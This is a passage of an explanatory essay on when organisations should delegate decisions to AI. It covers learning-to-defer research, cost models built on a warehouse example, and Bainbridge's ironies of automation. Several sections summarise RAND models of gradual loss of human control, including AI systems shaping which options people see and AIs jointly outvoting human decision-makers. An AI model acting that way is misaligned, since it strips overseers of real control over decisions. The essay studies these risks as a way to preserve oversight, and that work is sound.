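Chow's rule gives every rejected case the same cost, as if the person who takes it over were equally good at all of them. In the sorted example above, the planner was only 91.8% reliable on the doubtful tenth of orders. If those orders are hard for everyone and the buyer gets 10% of them wrong, asking costs £1,050 and acting costs £820. The planner should then keep them, even though it is well below the general threshold of 97.5%. The rule needs an error rate for the buyer that depends on the case, x:

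p(x) > 1 − h(x) − k/L.

Researchers call the attempt to learn both sides of this comparison "learning to defer". Madras and colleagues proposed the first framework in 2018 by including the human expert's decision in the loss function, according to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023). In the simplest case, k is zero, so the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

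In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) found a practical way to train a model to decide when to defer to an expert. They gave the model one extra possible answer, "defer". Training minimises a penalty that falls as the model puts more weight on the correct answer and, if the expert was right about that case, on "defer". They proved that the method is consistent, meaning that the model with the lowest penalty also makes the best choices about when to defer. The proof assumes that the model can represent any function, which is not true of real models.

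Training the model and the deferral rule together can be better than training the model first, because training can then focus the model on cases that people find difficult. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) analysed the gap between the two approaches in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*. Their theorem covers only the worst case, but an experiment with images also favoured joint training. All these methods need records of what people decided on the same cases, and such records are scarce. The methods also need a good estimate of the expert's reliability. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) developed a training method that improves this estimate in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, as Tailor and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Defer to a Population*.

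People's error rates change during the day, too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Early in the morning they correctly cleared about 83% of the cases without cancer, but by late morning only 72%. If the buyer's error rate rises from 2% to 6% over a shift, the planner's threshold should fall from 97.5% to 93.5%.

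Mou and colleagues trained a system to follow changes in an expert's accuracy. They simulated experts whose accuracy at labelling images rose and fell as it did for real annotators. For one annotator, whose accuracy dropped sharply after the thirtieth of 50 images, the combined accuracy of person and machine rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. For another, it rose by less than a percentage point. Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline, since hiding the expert's recent results from the system lowered the combined accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though there were only 200 answers per annotator. In a test on chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the radiologists' decline to tell the methods apart, so the result doesn't indicate how much a hospital would gain.

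### How authority affects effort

Even a good estimate of the buyer's error rate may become inaccurate once the company acts on it. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) built an economic model of an employer who can give a decision to an employee or an AI. In their model, the AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants. The employee can work to find out which options are good, but has less reason to do so if the AI will make the decision.

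Athey and colleagues show that an employer who needs that effort is more likely to leave the decision with the employee. The employer may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or adopt an AI that may be biased. These choices look wasteful if one compares only error rates.

The warehouse could have a version of this problem. Suppose the buyer phones suppliers every morning and enters any expected delays, which the planner then uses. After delegation the buyer stops calling, and the planner's error rate rises from 1% to 3%. Its expected cost per order rises from £100 to £300, which is more than the £250 expected when the buyer decided. Athey and colleagues' model is theoretical, so it can't establish how often people reduce their effort in this way or by how much. A company can find out by measuring the planner's error rate again some months after the change.

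### Adjusting authority as beliefs change

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) and *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) both model authority as something to revise continually.

In Dixon's model, an organisation can't directly observe the conditions it is in. It assigns probabilities to several possible conditions, such as different states of a market, and updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. In a simpler case, the company thinks after a software update that there is a 5% chance the planner has a fault that raises its error rate from 1% to 10%. The expected error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%, which is below the break-even rate of 2.5%, so the company keeps delegating.

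Then the planner makes a mistake. A faulty planner is ten times as likely to make one, so the odds of a fault rise from 5:95 to 50:95, a probability of about 34%. The expected error rate is now about 4.1%, so the buyer should take over. If the planner keeps making suggestions and someone checks them, 11 correct ones in a row are enough to bring the expected rate back under 2.5%. A fixed rule based on the planner's long-run average would hardly have reacted to one mistake.

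Dixon doesn't switch authority fully on or off. The model blends the AI's recommendation with one from an established reference method:

decision = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation).

If the planner's recommendation has a weight α of 0.25, and it recommends 600 cartons while the old formula gives 400, the company orders 450. This suits quantities such as orders and investments, but not all-or-nothing actions such as sending an email. The model lowers α as a risk score rises. The score is the product of how uncertain the organisation is, how sharply its beliefs have just moved, and the loss it expects. Oddly, this means an organisation completely certain that the worst has happened gets a score of zero. Dixon includes a separate penalty for operational risk and says that other formulas could replace this one.

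In simulated investing, with 500 runs for each kind of AI, Dixon found these average annual growth rates:

| Simulated AI | Reference method alone | AI alone | Adjusted authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad throughout | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Adjusting authority reduced the largest fall in the portfolio's value from 35% to 12.5% when the AI failed, but captured only about a third of the extra growth available when the AI was perfect. The company would have done better to ignore a bad AI.

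Dixon also compared the model with five simpler policies. The model came first in three of four conditions. In the fourth, where the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that shifted decisions towards the reference method won. But Dixon scored all the policies on a measure built around the model's aims, which gave the model an advantage. Its average rank for investment performance equalled that of a plain confidence threshold.

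In a replay of historical market data, as Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the model raised the AI's authority from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended. But the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon states that the replay was meant to check how the model allocates authority, not to find a profitable strategy. It does not show that an organisation would earn more by using the model.

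Azevedo's model estimates how long a system can run before people need to intervene. In simplified form,

time = (achievable quality − required quality − allowance for complexity) / rate of decline.

For a software workflow that Azevedo reconstructed, the safe interval was (0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046) / 0.012, or about 5.3 periods. If quality declines twice as fast, the interval halves. Simulations closely reproduced this relationship, though the formula overestimated the actual times by about 20%. Azevedo describes the simulations as internal checks because the simulator used the formula's assumptions. He did not compare the model with strong alternatives.

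Azevedo's most useful point for the basic rule is that human corrections hide how often the machine is wrong, a problem called masking. Suppose the planner gets 5% of orders wrong and the buyer catches four out of five of those mistakes. The company's records then show an error rate of 1%, which seems to justify delegation. Once the buyer stops checking, the true rate of 5% costs £500 per order, twice as much as leaving the decision with the buyer. Azevedo's remedy, which needs no elaborate model, is to record the machine's answers before and after correction and base its authority on the uncorrected ones.

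### What expected cost leaves out

Two systems with the same average loss can carry very different risks. Suppose the company places 100 large orders a day. If the planner's mistakes are independent, it makes about one a day and loses £10,000. If instead it makes no mistakes except when a faulty price feed makes every order wrong, which has a 1% chance of happening each day, the average error rate is still 1% and delegation still appears to gain £15,000 a day on average. But a day with a faulty feed loses £1 million. If that would bankrupt the company, its chance of surviving 250 working days is 0.99^250, or about 8%.

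Correlated errors can turn many affordable losses into one that the company can't survive, even though they don't change the expected total when losses simply add up. They are also easy to miss. In Azevedo's simulations of workflows whose parallel steps relied on one source, average quality fell by less than 1%, but quality at the final step fell by 29% when that source failed. The company therefore needs a daily loss limit as well as a favourable average.

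The basic rule also leaves out the value of what a decision teaches. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers to an expert can't detect when the expert's performance has recovered, because it gets the expert's results only on the cases it hands over. They suggest deferring occasionally to check. In the original example, sending one order in a hundred to the buyer at random would cost an extra 0.01 × £150 = £1.50 per order, averaged over all orders. That is a small price for up-to-date evidence about the buyer, though one order a day gives only about 250 results a year.

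People may also object to delegation for reasons unrelated to the result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send emails. Some students were unhappy when the agent acted without showing them its plan, even though they rated the result as successful. The paper calls this delegation regret. Drafting and sending an email to a professor produced the lowest trust (3.1 out of 5) and the strongest wish to approve the action first (4.65 out of 5).

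The study was small, and only one task involved sending something to another person, so it can't separate the effect of an irreversible action from that of a visible one. A company could count such discomfort as another drawback of delegation. Treating it as a drawback to be weighed works less well for someone who believes that certain decisions, such as a prison sentence, should be made by people even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

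Even where only costs matter, the four numbers describe the period in which the company measured them, and a disruption can change all of them at once. It can also make delay more expensive, which can strengthen the apparent case for delegation just when the planner's error rate is most in doubt.

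## Why autonomy is most tempting where it is least reliable

Organisations want autonomy most when they have the least evidence that it will work. When a port strike holds up deliveries, the warehouse has more orders to decide, less time for each, and perhaps only one buyer who understands shipping routes, so letting the planner decide becomes more attractive. But the planner's record comes from calmer weeks and is a poor guide to how it will perform during a strike.

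Two effects of a strike favour delegation under the rule (a − h)L < k. The strike raises k, the cost of involving the buyer, because orders wait in a queue while the shelves empty. It also raises h, the buyer's error rate, because the buyer is overloaded and faces unfamiliar problems. The strike may also raise a, the planner's error rate, which counts against delegation, but the company finds this out last. A manager can see the queue on the buyer's desk the same morning, while a wrong order may go unnoticed until the lorry arrives.

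Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* describes a similar combination in war. Forces in Gaza and Ukraine, uncertain what the enemy intends, have used AI decision support that works faster and processes more data than people can. The essay gives no figures on how well these systems performed.

Duke CE puts the paradox more strongly, claiming that wrongly delegating a decision does more harm as the environment becomes less predictable. That may often be true, but it doesn't follow from the argument above, which is about evidence. A planner that nobody has tested in a strike may still handle one well.

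### The delegation rule during a disruption

Suppose the strike raises the planner's error rate from 1% to 10%, the buyer's from 2% to 5%, and the cost of involving the buyer from £50 to £800. The expected costs per order are then:

| | Mistake costs £10,000 | Mistake costs £30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner decides | £1,000 | £3,000 |
| Buyer decides | £1,300 | £2,300 |
| Gain from delegating | £300 | −£700 |
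| Apparent gain if the manager still assumes a = 1% | £1,200 | £2,000 |

When mistakes are cheaper, delegation still saves £300 an order. The planner is now wrong twice as often as the buyer, but the extra mistakes cost less than waiting for the buyer. When mistakes are more expensive, delegation loses £700 an order. It breaks even when a mistake costs k/(a − h) = £16,000.

A manager who keeps assuming a 1% error rate would delegate both before and after the strike. Before the strike, delegating an order with £30,000 at stake gained £350. After it, the manager would expect to gain £2,000, almost six times as much, but delegation now loses money.

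The mistake may not last long if results come back quickly. At an error rate of 10%, 30 orders have only about a 4% chance of containing no mistakes, so 30 results would usually reveal the problem. But if deliveries take 12 days and the company places 10 of these orders a day, it will have placed 120 before it sees the first result, with an expected loss of £84,000.

Suspecting that the planner has got worse isn't enough reason to stop delegating. With £30,000 at stake, delegating breaks even at an error rate of h + k/L, or about 7.7%. If the manager thinks the true rate is either 1% or 10%, the expected rate passes 7.7% only when the manager is more than 74% sure that the true rate is 10%. Below that, stopping costs more on average than it saves. The company may still want to stop sooner if the planner's mistakes are likely to happen all at once.

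### Where the paradox fails

The paradox applies only when whatever makes a decision urgent also changes the link between cues and outcomes, as a strike does. Other urgent situations remain predictable. Automatic collision avoidance in aircraft has only seconds to act, but the laws of motion are the same in an emergency as on any other flight. The rush before Christmas makes delay expensive, but if sales follow the same pattern every December, the planner's record remains a good guide.

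People also perform worse under pressure, so a fair comparison is between a machine and an expert in the same crisis. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, half the images had a time limit. Time pressure made the experts' unaided estimates worse, and the AI's help reduced this effect.

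The limits of AI also change, and in weather forecasting they change quickly. In April 2026, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) seemed to confirm the paradox. Leading AI models did very well on standard tests, but they underestimated how often weather would break records and by how much. A leading physics-based model did better. The University of Geneva's account of the research, *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, concluded that the AI models needed more evaluation and improvement before being used autonomously in early warning systems.

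Two papers in October disputed the general conclusion. The AI models in the April test each gave a single forecast, and their training had pushed that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. A model that reports only the average will forecast 39°C, so it won't predict a new record even though the chance of one is 50%.

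In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested systems that produce a range of forecasts on record-high temperatures over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For WeatherNext 2, an AI model, the share was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based misses to about the same level as WeatherNext 2's, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records.

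*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems with the same physics-based one. The AI systems forecast record heat and cold better at almost every range, and their lead for heat grew as temperatures went further past the old record. For wind, their lead shrank as the records became more extreme. In a separate check on single-forecast models, changing only the dataset treated as the truth could reverse the ranking.

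Both papers cover a single year, and part of the reversal comes from a fairer test rather than better systems. Weather is unusually well suited to machine learning because there are decades of data and forecasts can be checked within days. Even so, record-breaking heat is no longer evidence that a learned system must fail when conditions go beyond its training data.

Outdated estimates can therefore also be too pessimistic. Suppose an update cuts the planner's error rate during strikes to 2%, but the manager still believes it is 10%. Sending the buyer an order with £30,000 at stake then wastes £1,700.

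### Do people hand over the hard cases?

The paradox also assumes that people really do turn to machines when decisions get harder. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested this in three experiments with 1,500 participants, who guessed how many people were in a photograph. The participants then received advice and could change their answers. Some heard that the advice came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. The advice itself was the same. The researchers measured reliance as

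weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants relied more on both kinds of advice when the photographs were crowded, and the extra weight they gave the algorithm over the crowd grew by 0.035 to 0.038, a small but consistent effect. This shows that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a crowd's, but it doesn't show that they would have let the algorithm decide.

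*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, found the opposite pattern for uncertainty. In some of its studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. More of them chose their own as outcomes became less predictable. This happened even when participants recognised that the algorithm did better on average, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*

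The two results are compatible, because a question can be hard without being unpredictable. The number of people in a crowded photograph is definite, and a machine may well count them better than a person. Nobody can reliably forecast next quarter's demand exactly, so people see less to gain from a machine and take a chance on their own judgment. This is evidence against a purely psychological version of the paradox, since people left to their own preferences may avoid algorithms in the least predictable fields. If organisations delegate there anyway, it is probably because of workload, deadlines and cost.

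People do seem to rely more on algorithms when their workload is high. In the laboratory experiment in *Algorithm Reliance*, participants used an algorithm's advice to serve customers, and they were more willing to follow it when customers arrived faster. Participants with a good algorithm made better recommendations than those without an algorithm, while those with a poor one did slightly worse. When the workload was high and the algorithm was good, participants increasingly followed it by default, and only this group served customers faster than people without an algorithm.

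Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools, including AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that it does robust, and uses one-hour and four-hour programming tasks to check a new measure of reliance on AI. Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed, since some studies found less reliance when time was short. In their own study, experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. The rate at which they abandoned correct answers for wrong advice stayed at about 7%, but their errors were larger when they did so.

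Relying on a machine for hard cases can be sensible. In the *Adapting to the algorithm* experiments, participants knew the algorithm's accuracy and received feedback on their own accuracy. Most asked for its help mainly on the harder items and ignored or overruled it on the easier ones. But the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that users who lack expertise tend to rely more on AI advice as a task becomes more complex, often when they shouldn't. A company short of experts in a crisis is likely to have many such users.

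Work with current AI suggests that people also react weakly to evidence of its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Going by that record, the chance was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents, so a 20-cent fall in value lowered bids by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which gave them some reason to discount its record. Failures on easy diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

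Scepticism about AI persists too. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models made close to the best possible choices under uncertainty, yet participants didn't believe AI would improve their own decisions. This scepticism may be fading. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites studies in which people became more willing to delegate as AI improved, and were more willing to delegate difficult tasks. It cautions that much of this research relies on what people said they would do rather than on observed behaviour.

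### Delegating to avoid blame

A manager may also want to delegate to escape responsibility, regardless of how well the machine performs. Duke CE suggests that a mistake is a problem for a leader's career if the leader made it, but becomes the vendor's problem if an algorithm did. In the strike example, delegating an order with £30,000 at stake loses the company £700. A manager who values escaping responsibility at £1,000 will still want to delegate it.

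The best evidence for this motive comes from *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), which reports two experiments with 5,639 participants. Each participant could choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A supplements for seven, or delegate the choice. Those who could delegate to an AI knew nothing about how it would decide. In the larger study, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI, compared with 18.3% when it was another person. Among people who found the choice very easy, 16.8% delegated, compared with 41.0% of those who found it very difficult.

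When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its abilities slightly higher when the money was real (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). Hüholt and Szech interpret this as people talking themselves into trusting the machine so that they can pass on the responsibility. But in the first study, the belief that the AI would decide better was a more common stated reason for choosing it than the wish to hand over responsibility. Most participants in both studies made the decision themselves.

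Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, found that 288 young professionals and graduate students tended to delegate dismissals, rather than promotions, to an algorithm. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide with a stranger. About 35% chose to have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this took much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than those who didn't. Because people chose whether to involve ChatGPT, the comparison alone can't show that using it made them less generous.

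Delegating decisions to AI may not help people avoid blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to imagine a harmful mistake by a two-member lending team. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the human member. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, similarly reports that marketing managers felt more responsible for ethically questionable decisions when AI was involved.

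Blame probably depends partly on who carries out the decision. In a hacking scenario in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants put more of the blame on whichever party did the hacking, whether human or AI. If that holds for companies, a manager who works alongside an AI will keep most of the blame, while one who lets it act alone may escape some. Managers who want to avoid blame would then have a reason to delegate decisions fully rather than use the AI only for advice.

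The wish to shift responsibility can also make people check less carefully. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group experiment in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals reviewed the same flawed document. Those who believed that a named AI "employee" had written it found fewer errors, felt less accountable, and were more likely to ask a colleague to check it. A manager who feels less responsible for an AI's work may still be blamed for its mistakes.

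### Competition and gradual loss of control

Competition can push a company to delegate even when it knows the correct error rate. An NDTV Profit opinion article argues that a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does, so people may give up control because it makes economic sense. The article offers no data, but a simple model shows how this could happen.

Suppose two warehouses serve the same customers during the strike, and delegating costs each of them £700 per order in extra mistakes. If only one delegates, it answers customers sooner and takes £1,000 of profit per order from the other, so it gains £300 overall. If both delegate, neither wins customers from the other and each loses £700. Each firm therefore does better by delegating, whether or not its rival does, but both would be better off if neither did. Competition corrects this only if customers notice the mistakes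 before the more careful firm goes out of business.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) modelled the combined effect many such choices could have. They used social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question together, and minimal if it needs all of them to do so. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

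In a committee of three managers that decides by majority, any two managers form a minimal decisive coalition. If an AI replaces one manager, the other two can still outvote it. If a second AI replaces another, the two AIs can outvote the last manager. If both AIs run on the same model and always agree, they decide every question, even though a person still attends each meeting. This is close to the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything.

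*Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) presents a model in which people can lose control in three ways. An organisation can remove them from decisions, give AI systems a say alongside them, or let AI determine which options they see. Boudreaux calls the last the most subtle, because people never learn about the options that the AI left out. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The model gives researchers something to measure, but it doesn't show how much control people have lost in any real organisation.

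Boudreaux also says people might be unable to take decisions back, because removing AI from many connected processes would be expensive and people might no longer have the skills to replace it. In the warehouse example, lost skill could make a bad delegation look right. Suppose the company leaves the planner in charge after the strike and the buyer gets out of practice, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. In the next strike, the buyer gets 12% of orders wrong instead of 5%. With £30,000 at stake, leaving an order to the buyer now costs £4,400, against £3,000 for the planner. Delegation is now the cheaper choice, although it was a mistake in the first strike and the planner hasn't improved.

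## What happens to people who must supervise and take over

When a company hands its orders to a planner, its buyer loses practice and faces other problems too. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described several of these in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where machines ran the process and people supervised. The short paper argues from other researchers' studies, and some 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by late 2016.

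### The tasks that remain

Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable. Bainbridge pointed out that designers make mistakes too, and that they leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those tasks may not form a sensible job, and designers may give little thought to helping operators do them. In the warehouse, the buyer might still handle strikes and depot fires but no longer place the routine orders that taught the buyer how each supplier behaves.

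Operators still have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and the process swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a jump in temperature comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than in routine operation.

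Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. Many supervisors of automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and she reported concern that the plants were relying on skills that later generations wouldn't have. Likewise, a buyer who joins the warehouse after the planner is introduced may never learn to place a difficult order.

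Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Suppose the planner fails at half past three and 40 orders must go out by four. If the buyer needs 20 minutes to find out which lorries have left and which suppliers are on strike, and then 5 minutes per order, the buyer will have time to consider only two orders properly.

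Supervisors also struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

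Bainbridge's most serious objection is that people who must judge a computer's decisions have an impossible task. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator can't check its reasoning as it works, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

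"Impossible" is too strong when the operator knows a decisive fact that the computer doesn't, such as the professor's broken leg. But without such a fact, the buyer can't recalculate 40 forecasts by eye to find the wrong one.

### Predictability and time

Bainbridge wrote that the problems of automatic and manual control depend on how predictable the process is. A plant might automate normal running and shutdown but leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people. This division can be reasonable, but it gives people the least predictable part of the job and little practice at it.

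She then considered how long a person has to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. An aircraft in the air can't shut down, so somebody or something must stabilise it. If a process can safely wait for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If there is less time, operators may be able to gain a few minutes by using responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator.

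Some failures, such as those in a pressurised water reactor, develop within seconds and without warning. Bainbridge said engineers must provide a reliable automatic response to these failures, whatever it costs. If they can't, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

Time can therefore matter more than the error rates in the delegation rule. A buyer who makes better decisions than the planner with ten minutes to think may be no help with only ten seconds. A system that falls back on a person needs to call early enough for that person to understand the problem.

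Automation can also delay the warning by hiding a fault. A controller may compensate for a slow leak, so that nobody notices the leak until the controller can no longer keep up. In the warehouse, a planner might respond to a failing supplier by ordering a little earlier each week. The shelves stay full, so nobody looks for another supplier until the first one stops delivering. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor unusual changes even while coping with them.

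Better training can't solve all of this. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures can't cover every case, and she found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

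People sometimes rely less on automation when they are under pressure. In one study that Bainbridge cites, operators let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. The customer-service experiment in the last section found the opposite. One possible reason for the difference is that these operators trusted themselves more than the computer when the work became difficult.

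### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), situation awareness researcher Mica Endsley described what she called the automation conundrum. As designers make a system more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

The conundrum doesn't mean that a more reliable machine always gives worse results. Suppose the planner makes 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 orders, and an alert buyer catches 90 of them, so 10 get through. An update halves the mistakes to 50. The buyer now finds so few that checking seems pointless, and catches only 70% of them. The number that get through rises to

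50 × 0.3 = 15.

If the update had cut the mistakes to 10, the company would have been no worse off even if the buyer had caught none. The danger is therefore greatest when a system is good enough that people stop paying attention but still fails fairly often. The few mistakes that remain may also be the hardest to notice.

Slides on a NASA training site list three reasons why people cope badly when automation fails. They may not notice the problem, may not understand it, or may have lost the skill to deal with it. The slides link poor understanding partly to the generation effect, in which people remember actions better when they chose them themselves. A buyer will probably remember ordering from a new supplier yesterday if the choice was their own, but may not if the planner made it.

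### What the experiments found

The main statistical evidence for this trade-off comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who helped write that analysis, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call the trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

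For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by how people performed with them. They treated two results as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. The averages were:

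| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |

These figures describe how consistently results moved in one direction, not how far, so a correlation of −0.337 doesn't mean that performance fell by a third. The individual experiments varied more than the averages suggest. Of the nine that tested people after a failure, five found that more automation made them do worse. Of the eleven that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

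The harm appeared mainly when the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of the six seem to have measured this, so the figure is much less certain than it looks. The researchers attributed the harm to the generation effect and advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern.

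A system can cross this boundary before anyone delegates a decision to it. If the planner only recommends 400 cartons, the buyer still has the authority to decide but no longer has to work out the quantity. By this account, a company that wants its buyer to be ready for a breakdown should show the buyer the forecast and let them choose the amount.

### The dispute over expert crews

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that these results apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four showed no clear pattern. The objection is fair, but the four experiments also provide little evidence against the effect. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no significant effect.

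*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer automation. In each scenario, one valve stuck open. More automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how well they handled the fault, and their situation awareness rose.

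In reply, Wickens and colleagues argued that the experiment hadn't tested the lumberjack effect, because the valve failed while the computer supporting the crew kept working. A working aid might well help people manage a fault elsewhere in the plant. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important certain readings were, because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

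Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own reports of feeling more out of touch as automation increased. They concluded that it was still unclear whether the effect applies to complex workplaces.

In 2024, Endsley rejected the first objection, because a stuck valve is typical of the failures that people face with real automation, but she largely agreed with the other four. She added that every scenario included a stuck valve, so the crews probably expected one after the first. Clear displays might also have kept them informed. In her view, the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few contrary results can't refute it. She also classified 58% of a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation as cases where people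 had lost awareness of the situation.

The accidents show that experienced pilots can lose track of what an aircraft is doing, but not how often this happens, because a list of accidents leaves out flights on which the automation prevented an accident or the pilots took over successfully.

The two experimenters answered that their crews had plenty of other work to do, and that many didn't find the remedy, closing a second valve, even after several scenarios. They had also repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios, and the degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time or task performance.

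Both sides may be right about the failures they studied. If the planner crashes, the buyer must do the planner's work without help, as people did in the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure. If a supplier goes bankrupt while the planner keeps working, the planner may free the buyer to deal with the bankruptcy, which is closer to the nuclear experiment. A company that wants to know how its staff would cope should test them with the planner switched off, with the planner giving wrong answers, and with the planner working normally while a supplier goes bankrupt.

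### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system can leave an operator very little time to stop it from firing. *Patriot Wars*, by an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes two modes (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

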